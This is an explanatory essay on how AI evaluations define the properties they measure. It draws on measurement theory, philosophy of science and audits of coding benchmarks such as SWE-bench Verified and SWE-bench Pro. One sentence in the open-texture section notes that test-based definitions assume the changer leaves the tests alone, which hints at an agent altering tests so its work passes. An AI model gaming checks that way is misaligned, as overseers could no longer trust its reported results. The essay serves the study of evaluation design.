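# Defining what an AI evaluation measures: precision against coverage

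## What does it mean to define what an evaluation measures?

An AI evaluation tests how far an AI system has some property, such as how well it writes code, how often it lies, or whether its written reasoning matches the way it reached its answer. Someone must define the property before anyone can test for it, and much of the disagreement over evaluations comes from that definition.

Suppose a language model has changed a computer program, and the program's owners want to know whether the change is good. They might define a good change as one after which the program passes its automated tests. A computer can apply this definition without human help and will reach the same verdict every time. But a change can meet this definition even if it copies a hundred lines from elsewhere in the program or is impossible to read, and the people who maintain the program may well reject it for either reason.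 The owners might instead define a good change as one that an experienced programmer would approve. This definition covers readability and everything else programmers care about, but programmers care about different things. One might approve a short, clever change that another rejects because clever code is hard to repair.

A definition strict enough to score mechanically tends to leave out part of what people mean by the property. If the definition keeps the full meaning, scorers have to decide the hard cases themselves, and they reach different answers. "Specification paradox" is a label for this tension, though its origin isn't settled.

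A definition is more precise the less it leaves to the scorer's judgement (this is unrelated to the statistical precision of an estimate). Its coverage is how much the definition and its tests include of what people mean by the property. Most interesting properties have several distinct parts, or facets. For example, readability is a facet of code quality. Psychologists call the property itself a "construct", and papers on AI often use "concept" or "phenomenon".

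### From an idea to a number

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), a political science paper that draws many of its examples from attempts to score countries on democracy, separates four levels, from idea to score. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme to generative AI. The first level, the background concept, is the full range of meanings that people attach to the idea. The second, the systematised concept, is the particular formulation that a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. The third is the instrument, the tool that produces scores, such as a test suite, a classifier or a set of instructions for human raters. The fourth is the measurements themselves.

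Researchers move from the first level to the second by systematisation, and from the second to the third by operationalisation. They reach the fourth by applying the instrument to data. They also return to earlier levels when scores look odd, to repair the instrument or rethink the definition.

Wallach and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, illustrate the whole scheme with one example: measuring how much text that demeans social groups a system built on a language model produces. The background concept covers every social group and every sense in which a text might demean one. The first narrowing limits the groups, for example to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The second picks a definition, such as text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or text that otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. That definition is still too broad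 to score, because two careful readers could disagree about whether a joke meets it.

A still narrower definition scores an output by counting patterns of language that researchers in social psychology, sociolinguistics and related fields have linked to demeaning text. The patterns are equating a group with an animal, calling for it to be treated like one, and comparing it to an inanimate object, a disease or a disorder. People could apply this definition fairly consistently, but it misses common slurs and the habit of calling people with disabilities "inspirational". It also counts a mild comparison the same as a vicious one.

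The definition still needs an instrument. Wallach and colleagues imagine human annotators who count the patterns with the help of written guidelines, which means someone must choose the annotators. Sociolinguists are practised at identifying linguistic patterns, members of the groups know from experience what demeans them, and crowdworkers probably cost the least but may need more training. Hiring only one of these groups means doing without what the others know. In an earlier, shorter paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), Wallach, Desai and colleagues instead imagined a classifier, a model trained to label each output according to whether the patterns are present or absent. An output with one slighting comparison may then get the same label as an output with ten, so the two instruments produce numbers that mean different things even though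 the patterns are the same.

Finally, evaluators have to choose which outputs to apply the instrument to. If they want to know what a typical user will encounter, they might draw a random sample from a period of ordinary use, which leaves out what people can extract by deliberately provoking the system. If they want to build safeguards, they might collect those provoked outputs instead and leave out ordinary use. Either way, a reader who sees the resulting number under the heading "demeaning text" cannot tell that it covers only three groups, a handful of patterns and one kind of use.

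According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often appear to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks (standard tests) of stereotyping in language models. Both give a high-level definition of a stereotype and then rely on crowdworkers to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one. In other cases, the choices are built into the instrument. Anyone who measures how much a model regurgitates its training data has to decide whether a repeated passage must be 30 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process) or 50, and whether a translation counts. These choices are easy to program, and each one changes what the final figure measures.

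An explicit definition lets people outside the field object in time. A disabled reader, for example, can dispute a list of linguistic patterns, but few people can dispute a classifier. Wallach and colleagues argue that it is no longer enough that existing evaluations, however flawed, "kind of work" and that everyone uses them, now that people deploy the systems in more and more real settings. They expect the four levels to expose a measurement's shortcomings more often than cure them, and do not claim that an explicit definition makes a measurement sound.

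### Reliability, validity and two ways to fail

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scorings of the same thing agree. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property. The test suite in the programming example is about as reliable as an instrument can be, but that is not evidence that the changes it passes are good.

Adcock and Collier describe two positions on whether an unreliable instrument can be valid. One is that scores with random error may still be right on average, and in that sense valid. The other is that scores with large random error cannot be valid. Much depends on what the scores are for. An average over thousands of outputs can be accurate even when random error makes the verdict on any single output worthless.

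A test can lack validity because it omits part of the property it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. It can also lack validity because something other than the property influences the score. This is usually called construct-irrelevant variance, though the textbook chapter *Unified validity and threats* uses the term "misrepresentation". Adcock and Collier give an example of each fault from the study of democracy. Several scholars included universal suffrage in their definitions of democracy but scored countries on male suffrage alone. Another, Tatu Vanhanen, measured political competition partly by the share of votes that went to parties other than the largest, and critics replied that this also captured the structure of the party system, which is a different matter. The second fault also occurs in AI evaluations. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence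 that scores for mathematical reasoning can correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a system's training data.

Evidence about validity comes in several kinds, three of which matter most here:

- Content validity is the extent to which the definition and the instrument take in the important parts of the property and nothing foreign to it.
- Convergent validity is the extent to which scores resemble those from other, already validated instruments for the same or a similar property.
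- Discriminant validity is the extent to which scores differ from those for a different property, so that a count of demeaning text does not merely reproduce a count of hostile text.

The political scientists Adcock and Collier judge validity only against the systematised concept, the specific definition a researcher adopts. If a company defines good code as code that passes the tests, then by their rule the test suite may be a valid measure, and a critic who says it misses readability disagrees with the definition. Wallach and colleagues, who are AI researchers, apply the same checks to the definition too, so a definition that omits readability can itself fall short on content validity. The older rule usefully separates objections to the measure from objections to the definition, which need different remedies. But people who read a benchmark score seldom see the definition and tend to assume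 the score covers the whole property, so the wider check seems better for AI.

Neither version implies that a background concept has one correct definition. Adcock and Collier advise researchers to defend a definition by the purpose it serves rather than argue about what the concept "really" means. Adcock still found this advice compelling when looking back on the article later.

Reliability between scorers needs a measure of its own, because two people who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

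κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of items on which two scorers agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own approval rate but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two programmers each approve 80 out of 100 code changes and give the same verdict on 74 of them. Pₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. Most of the 74% agreement arises because both programmers approve most changes.

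### How benchmark papers define their properties

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how researchers define what their benchmarks measure in practice. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a property. In GSM8K, for example, the property is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. The team started with 46,114 articles, published no later than 2024, from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

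Most of the articles (78.2%) define the property they measure. Of these definitions, 47.8% are contested, meaning that the property has many possible definitions or no clear one, as is typical of "harmlessness". The property is a composite in 61.2% of the benchmarks. For example, "agentic capabilities" include recognising what a user intends and producing well-formed output. Most benchmarks (81.3%) use exact matching for scoring, and 40.7% use no other metric. Language models act as judges in 17.1%, and humans give ratings in 13.0%.

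These figures are separate totals, so we can't tell from them how often a benchmark both targets a contested property and scores it by exact matching, which compares strings of characters. Exact matching is also not a flaw when a question has one right answer.

The 47.8% is a share of the definitions given, not of all benchmarks. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) restate the finding to say that more than half of the benchmarks have a contested definition or none at all. The review's tally supports this, with 225 entries marked contested, 203 marked widely agreed and 27 without a definition.

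Some of the review's other findings are more favorable to the field. Reviewers marked 253 benchmarks as claiming to measure only a subset of what their definition covers, and 196 as claiming to measure all of it. They judged the claims consistent with the scope of the definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. Many designers seem to know that their test is narrower than its name and write accordingly, but people who later quote the score may not keep to the same limits.

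To check how reliable their reviews were, Bean and colleagues had a random sample of 46 articles reviewed twice. The two reviewers agreed 95.1% of the time on whether the benchmark was publicly available, but only 53.7% of the time on whether the article explicitly defined the property being measured. The team corrected for chance with the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible answers and works better than the related Cohen's kappa when most answers are the same. For the yes-or-no question about definitions, the kappa is about 0.07, barely better than chance. The values for whether the property was contested (0.32) and whether it was composite (0.38) are higher but still low.

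So the 78.2% is a rough figure, and the percentages for contested and composite properties are not much more reliable. The reviewers ran into the same difficulty they were studying, because the question "Is the targeted phenomenon explicitly defined?" left each expert to decide how much explanation counts as a definition. The review also doesn't cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it describes academic practice up to 2024 and offers only weak evidence about the tests that AI developers run on their own systems.

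Bean and colleagues end with a checklist for benchmark designers. It begins with a precise and operational definition of the property, followed by a statement of scope that acknowledges any excluded aspects. They recommend measuring each component of a property separately. Where nobody agrees on a definition, they suggest it may help to state what the property is not (repeating a memorised answer, for instance, is not reasoning). The request for a list of exclusions implies that a precise definition will usually exclude something. The list is useful, but it does not put the missing parts back into the score, and designers can list only the omissions they have noticed. In the example of demeaning text, they would surely have recorded which social groups they left out, but probably not the word "inspirational".

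## Why does a more precise definition tend to cover less?

The quickest way to make a definition precise is to pick one part of the property that can be assessed without judgement, such as whether a program passes its tests, and treat it as the whole property. Physicists, philosophers and psychologists encountered the consequences decades before language models existed, and they disagreed about how much harm this narrowing does.

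### When the procedure becomes the definition

The physicist Percy Bridgman worried about definitions partly because of his own experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge failed, so he had to keep inventing new ways to measure pressure. Relativity had also shaken him, because physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, until Einstein asked how an observer would find out.

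Bridgman's *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) concluded that a concept means "nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, later called operationism or operationalism, the length of a house is the number of times a measuring rod fits along it when laid end to end in a specified way.

A surveyor who measures a large piece of land sights distant points, measures the angles between them and calculates distances on the assumption that light travels in straight lines. These operations differ from laying down a rod, so Bridgman accepted the odd conclusion that the surveyor's "optical" length is, strictly speaking, a different concept from "tactual" length and needs a different name. People use one name because the two procedures have so far given the same numbers. Bridgman thought this reasonable but risky, since more accurate experiments might one day show that the numbers differ.

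The philosopher of science Carl Hempel objected that the rule would create endless new concepts and defeat the aim of a simple, unified account of nature. In AI, the rule would mean that twenty coding benchmarks measure twenty different abilities, and that nobody could ask which of them measures coding ability best. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if a method defines a concept, the method is automatically valid, so nobody could discover that it measures the concept badly.

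The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people also use words outside measurement, so a measuring procedure can capture only one aspect of a word's meaning. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger operationally as the time since the last feeding. Any two experimenters with a clock will agree on that number, but a sick rat that refuses food will count as extremely hungry. Tolman knew that hunger was also a feeling, and wanted only something related to it that he could control. Later psychologists likewise treated operational definitions as provisional tools. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his claim about meaning was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

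Operationism therefore fails as a theory of what words mean, but Bridgman's advice about keeping records still holds. If two procedures share a name, someone should check that they agree wherever both apply, and should not assume that they agree elsewhere.

### Exactness and similarity as separate demands

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap saw the narrowing as part of "explication", the deliberate replacement of an inexact concept with a more exact one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. Similarity and exactness are separate requirements, so a definition can do well on one and badly on the other.

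Carnap wanted the new concept to be usable in most cases where people used the old one, but he permitted considerable differences between the two. His example was the everyday concept of a fish, which zoologists replaced with a narrower one that he called Piscis. The two concepts do not cover even approximately the same animals, but zoologists preferred Piscis because they could state more general laws with it.

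Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, describe a series of explications in which each gain in exactness narrowed the scope. Debaters in ancient Greece used every kind of argument, including analogies and generalisations from examples. Aristotle then defined a *syllogismos* as an argument whose conclusion follows by necessity from what has been laid down, which excludes analogies and examples. His formal system let anyone check an argument by rule, but only if the argument had two premises and one conclusion, all built from four sentence forms such as "All A is B" and "Some A is not B".

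Fruitfulness is supposed to make up for the lost coverage, and Dutilh Novaes and Reck give evidence that it can. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared trained professionals' predictions with those of simple formulas. In a typical study, counsellors predicted first-year students' grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes, and they could consult school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same input. Expert radiologists who look at the same chest X-ray on different days contradict themselves about 20% of the time.

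So a measure can ignore most of what experts consider relevant and still predict better than they do. But Meehl could compare both sets of predictions with the grades students later received. There is no later record of a program's true quality or a model's true honesty, so an evaluator who defines such a property more narrowly has no direct way to check whether the definition still covers what matters.

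Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that the point of an evaluation is to predict how a system will behave once people use it. On that view, an evaluator may narrow "reasoning" to correct answers on school word problems if the scores predict performance on other tasks that need reasoning. Evidence about those predictions provides an indirect check on the narrow definition. This is close to Carnap's defence of Piscis.

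### Cases nobody foresaw

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that, for most concepts about the world, no amount of care can close every gap in a definition. He called the reason "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies.

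Waismann's example was gold. Chemists of his time could identify gold by its spectrum, which seems completely precise. But suppose someone found a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, yet gave off a new kind of radiation. The definition would not settle whether the substance was gold, because nobody had considered the possibility.

He distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people know which cases cause trouble and can make the word precise by agreeing that a man is tall if his height is at least, say, 1.835 metres. With open texture, they don't know which cases will cause trouble. Margalit's *Open Texture* explains the argument that no set of rules can settle every possible case, because we cannot envisage them all.

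The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives the example of "mother", a word that seemed perfectly clear until technology made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. People can decide such cases one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Each option may leave other gaps.

Some philosophers think words for natural kinds avoid the problem. On this view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of gold, so science will settle the strange cases by discovering that nature. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes. A cook, for example, groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. The properties in AI evaluations seem more like the cook's categories. It is hard to imagine a discovery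 that would settle whether a working but unreadable program is "really" good code.

People often notice open texture when something they took for granted turns out to be false. Defining a good code change as one that passes the tests assumes that whoever makes the change leaves the tests alone. That was safe to assume of most human programmers, so there was little reason to write it down.

### More detail, less uncertainty, a smaller target

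The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the standard dictionary of measurement science, defines "definitional uncertainty" as the part of a measurement's uncertainty that arises because the definition of the quantity contains only a finite amount of detail. Even a better instrument cannot reduce the total uncertainty below this amount.

A steel rod one metre long grows by roughly 0.012 millimetres for each degree Celsius. If the definition of its length omits the temperature, and the workshop may be anywhere from 15 to 25 degrees, the rod has a range of lengths about 0.12 millimetres wide. Adding "at 20 degrees" to the definition would narrow that range, but using a perfect ruler would not. Bridgman followed this process down to very small scales with gauge blocks, which are metal blocks of accurately known thickness. The experimenter must first remove dirt from the blocks, then films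 of moisture, then films of gas. Eventually atoms limit the precision, because a block made of atoms has no definite edge.

Some disagreement between human raters also comes from an imprecise definition. If a definition of demeaning text does not establish whether a certain joke counts, someone has to add detail to the definition, because training the raters to read more carefully will not settle the question.

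The added detail also narrows the quantity being defined, from length to length at 20 degrees. Engineers lose almost nothing by this, because they know how steel expands and can calculate the length at 35 degrees. The evaluators in the example of demeaning text, who restricted their definition to three social groups, have no comparable law for predicting how a system treats a fourth. How much a narrow definition loses depends on how well the cases it leaves out can be predicted from the cases it covers.

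### What psychologists learned about consistent tests

Beyond a certain point, making the questions on a test agree more closely with one another can make the test less valid. The psychologist Jane Loevinger drew attention to this effect in 1954 and called it the attenuation paradox. Random error weakens, or attenuates, the correlation between a test and anything else, so psychologists who designed tests had good reason to want reliability, and it seemed that a more reliable test should also be more valid.

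A calculation shows how this can happen. Imagine a test of ten pass-or-fail questions, each of which half the people pass. Behind each question is a normally distributed tendency to get it right, and ability is the only thing these tendencies have in common. If ρ is the correlation between the tendencies behind any two questions, the squared correlation between the number of passes and ability is:

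r² = 10ρ / (π/2 + 9 arcsin ρ)

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in ability explained by a straight-line prediction from the scores. It rises from 0.40 when ρ is 0.1 to 0.82 when ρ is 0.7, but falls to 0.64 when ρ is 1. At that point everyone passes either all ten questions or none, so the test is perfectly consistent but gives no more information than a single question. Questions of varied difficulty would separate people better, though their pass-or-fail results would agree less closely.

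In the 1950s, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, psychologists who studied how people use tests to make decisions, described a related choice using the terms "bandwidth" and "fidelity" from communication engineering. An examiner with one hour can ask many questions about one ability and measure it dependably (high fidelity), or ask a few questions about each of many abilities and measure them all roughly (high bandwidth). Interviews typically take the second approach. Their roughness matters more when the decision is final than when later evidence can correct a wrong impression.

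Here the examiner has to choose because the hour is limited. With ten hours, the examiner could measure several abilities well.

### A worked illustration

A simple model shows when a narrow, strict measure does better than a broad, loose one. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a property is the average of k facets. Code quality, for example, might have four: passing the tests, readability, absence of duplicated code and ease of repair. Suppose also that the facets have the same variance across the systems being compared, and that every pair has the same correlation, c.

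The strict measure scores m of the facets without any error and ignores the rest. Its squared correlation with the property is:

r² = [(1 + (k − 1)c) / k] / [(1 + (m − 1)c) / m]

The top half is the variance of the whole property, and the bottom half is the variance of the part that the strict measure takes in, both relative to the variance of one facet. The loose measure scores the whole property but adds random noise that has nothing to do with any facet. Its squared correlation with the property equals its reliability, in the sense of the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between systems. (Cohen's kappa is a different statistic, so a kappa cannot be put directly into this comparison.)

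For a property with four facets, the strict measure gives these squared correlations:

| Facets measured | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each figure is also the reliability above which the loose measure does better. If the facets are unrelated, a strict measure of one facet does worse than any loose measure with a reliability above 0.25. If the facets correlate at 0.6, the loose measure needs a reliability above 0.70. If they correlate at 0.9, it needs a reliability above 0.93, so the evaluator may as well run the tests and ignore the other three facets.

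Paying for more scorers can also change the answer. If one scorer has a reliability of 0.40, the average of four such scorers has a reliability of about 0.73, provided their errors are independent. When c is 0.6, that average beats the strict measure of one facet, although a single scorer would not.

The model makes both measures look better than they would be in practice. Real test suites contain errors, and each error lowers the strict measure's score. Real scorers also share biases. If they all prefer long answers, they will agree more and their scores will look more reliable without measuring the property any better. The model also assumes that the loose scorers give each facet its proper weight, which amounts to assuming everyone agrees on what the property is.

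Assuming equal correlations can hide large differences between facets. Suppose that passing the tests correlates at only 0.2 with each of the other three facets, while those three correlate at 0.8 with each other. The average correlation is 0.5, for which the formula gives a squared correlation of 0.63 for any one facet. But the true figure is 0.26 for passing the tests and 0.78 for each of the other facets. Evaluators tend to choose the facet that a computer can score most easily, which may not correlate strongly with the others.

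The better choice therefore depends on how strongly the facets correlate, which evaluators can learn only by measuring all of them at least once. Even then, a correlation found in one set of systems may not hold for systems that developers later train to do well on one facet.

### Is this a paradox?

Dutilh Novaes and Reck think that every attempt to make an informal idea exact faces something like a paradox in the strict sense, meaning a set of plausible claims that lead to a contradiction. The exact version must match the informal idea to avoid changing the subject, but it must also differ from it to teach us anything new. They call this the paradox of adequate formalization and connect it to an older puzzle about philosophical analysis, in which it seems that an analysis can't be both correct and informative.

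Dutilh Novaes and Reck acknowledge in a footnote a reviewer's suggestion that the demands simply trade off against each other, but they maintain that something stronger is involved. The reviewer's description seems better, at least for evaluations. Similarity comes in degrees, as Carnap recognised, so a definition can match ordinary usage in most cases and depart from it in the few where that is useful.

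A longer definition can be both more precise and broader in coverage. Adding a list of slurs to the pattern-counting definition of demeaning text makes it cover more without leaving more to the annotators' judgement. Adding a rule that calling a disabled person "inspirational" counts as demeaning extends the coverage further. But that rule also covers a sports report that calls a disabled champion's final race inspirational, so someone has to write a precise exception.

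Long definitions take a lot of work to apply as well as to write. Burden points out that the number of samples needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. A task with three features that each have ten settings has 1,000 combinations to test, and a task with six such features has a million. The number grows much more slowly if evaluators can score the facets separately on the same outputs, but then they learn less about how a system behaves in unusual combinations of circumstances.

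Software engineers have long known that more detail can make a specification worse. A requirement may specify a particular method when only the result matters, and so exclude a product that achieves it another way. It may also state an ideal that nobody can check. *Under Specification* (2006) gives the example of a set of voting standards that required the presentation of the options to be "optimised for the voter".

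In *On the Nature of Bias and Defects in the Software Specification Process*, Straub and Zelkowitz compare the set of systems that satisfy the written specification with the set that would solve the customer's problem. A specification that is too tight excludes some systems that would solve the problem, and an incomplete one admits some that would not. Most specifications, they say, have both faults. A definition of good code can have both too. It can reject a sound change for breaking a formatting rule and accept a terrible one because no rule mentions duplicated code.

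Straub and Zelkowitz give an example from a NASA laboratory, where specifications for satellite simulators assumed that programmers would use FORTRAN. This caused no trouble, and even helped, until a team tried to write a simulator in Ada and had to rewrite the specifications first. Straub and Zelkowitz also analysed about 8,000 software faults from the same laboratory. In 41% of them, programmers or designers had left something out, and in another 15% they had both left something out and put something wrong in. The laboratory attributed about three-quarters of all the faults to coding, but Straub and Zelkowitz suspect that many of the omissions began as gaps in a specification. Their counts cannot confirm this, since a programmer can also forget something that the specification clearly requires.

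Most of the tension between precision and coverage therefore comes from limited budgets, and evaluators with more time and money can have more of both. Some difficulties would remain even with an unlimited budget. One is Waismann's problem of unforeseen cases, since nobody can write a rule for a situation they have not thought of. Another is vagueness. If people have no settled view on whether a man of 1.83 metres is tall, anyone who defines "tall" exactly must decide a question that the ordinary word leaves open. This usually does little harm, because it affects only borderline cases.

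Disagreement about the property itself is a bigger problem. When two programmers disagree about whether clever code is good code, a precise definition can match one programmer's view or set a compromise, but it can't match both views, however long it is.

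## What goes wrong when the definition is too narrow?

Coding benchmarks illustrate the problems with a narrow definition well because researchers have checked their scores against the judgement of people who maintain the programs. A benchmark that equates good code with passing tests may reject a correct change that differs from the one the tests' author had in mind, or accept a change with a flaw the tests do not check for.

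### How "resolves the issue" becomes "passes these tests"

SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss its faults. In August 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, worked with the benchmark's authors to release a screened set of 500 tasks called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how each task works:

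1. Someone reports a problem with a project, known as an issue. A programmer fixes it and writes tests for the fix.
2. The benchmark's designers sort the tests. Those that fail before the fix and pass after it show whether a change resolves the issue. Those that pass both times show whether a change has broken anything else.
3. An AI agent, meaning a model that can read files, edit them and run commands, receives the text of the issue and the program as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests.
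4. Evaluators run both sets of tests on the agent's version. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

These steps narrow "resolves the issue" to "behaves like the original programmer's fix, in the cases that programmer tested". The programmer wrote the tests to check that one fix and had no reason to make them fair to other possible fixes.

The tests can be unfair to the agent. In one task, a user of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, complains that the program ignores an option called "copy". The issue leaves open what should happen instead, but the tests require the program to warn that the option is obsolete, in the exact wording that the programmers agreed on in a discussion the agent cannot read.

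To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the benchmark. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious flaw. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. Developers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and some tasks had both flaws. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the screened version.

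The developers rated every task for those two flaws. They had no separate question about whether the tests might accept a bad solution, and could mention this only in the category for other major issues. The screening therefore mainly targeted tests that reject good solutions.

### Tests that reject correct work

It did not remove all of them. By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. In the audit that OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes, the company picked 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

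- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests insist on one way of writing the solution. One set of tests looks for a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, and so rejects any solution that calls the function something else.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for things that the description leaves out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer fixed three faults at once and the tests check all three.
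- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose 138 problems that a model often failed. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, their review of how researchers test code repairs. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. A programmer who solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so better programming could raise it by only about three points.

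OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the description does not ask for, and the model's written reasoning includes the fact that a later version of the software introduced it. Tests that accept only one solution reward a model for having seen that solution in training, so a score meant to measure coding ability partly measures recall. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer one with longer tasks.

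In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, and two separate reviews then examined them. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the two results as about 30%.

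The company sorted the flaws into overly strict tests, descriptions that omit something the tests require, misleading descriptions, and tests that check too little. It reported a percentage only for the last type, which the agents found in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. In one task with a misleading description, the instructions show a line that begins with one space, but the tests require two.

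OpenAI conducted both audits, and it sells models that compete on these benchmarks. It had some reason to dislike SWE-bench Pro in particular. Its coding agent, using the GPT-5.5 model, scored 31 points on that benchmark, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The best corroboration comes from a team with the opposite interest. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, include one of the original benchmark's authors, and they repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. They counted each task once, under the main defect they dealt with:

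| Defect | Effect on scores | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading software or setup decides the result | Correct work fails | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | Task becomes too easy | 18 | 4 |
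| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

The 480 repaired tasks did not necessarily produce 480 wrong results. In 223 of these tasks, the team changed only the grading files, often to stop them from running tests unrelated to the task. The 141 tasks with unstated requirements, 19% of the benchmark, are closer to what OpenAI was counting.

Deciding that a test is too strict also takes judgement, and some auditors now ask for proof. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. When a model flags a test as possibly unfair, an agent must write a different fix that follows the instructions, then run the tests to show that this fix fails. Language models still decide whether the alternative is reasonable. Dan and colleagues checked their repairs by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor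 its solution, work from the new instructions alone. The repair went ahead only if that engineer's code passed.

Repairing the instructions can also narrow what a benchmark measures. In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac, and the tests expected the name "Sample" where the instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". No agent had solved it. Once the instructions said to remove the ending, all five systems in the comparison did. The repair makes the task fairer, but each added sentence removes a decision that the agent would otherwise have had to make. Real issues are often vague, and working out what the user needs is part of resolving them. A benchmark with complete instructions measures the narrower ability to follow a specification.

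### Tests that accept poor work

Some code changes pass the tests and still do not work. Wu and colleagues describe PatchDiff, an audit of 877 changes that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The auditors ran all of the developers' available tests, including those the benchmark leaves out, and 68 of the changes failed. They also generated new inputs to compare each change with the original programmer's fix, and 260 of the 877 behaved suspiciously differently. People examined 77 of those and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. More tests would not settle most of those cases, because nobody had established what the program was supposed to do.

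Adding tests can also bring back the first fault. SWE-ABS, a project that Wu and colleagues also review, wrote extra tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that in 53 tasks, some new tests were tied to the particular behaviour of the original fix. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how well AI-written tests separate correct changes from incorrect ones. The setup that scored highest at catching incorrect changes, at 88.57%, accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

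Adding more tests of this kind will never cover readability or documentation. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, looked at those qualities in August 2025. Its *Research Update* describes how an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, several times each. The agent passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its changes, one per task, and judged that none could be merged (adopted into the program) without substantial extra work.

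Only four of the 15 changes passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and two were hard to read or had similar problems. One did not do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each passing change. The tasks had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average.

Except for failures to do the main job, these faults were about as common in the changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. If that holds more widely, we can learn little about the other aspects of code quality from whether a change passes the tests. But four passing changes are far too few to establish this, and METR's own researchers did the reviewing.

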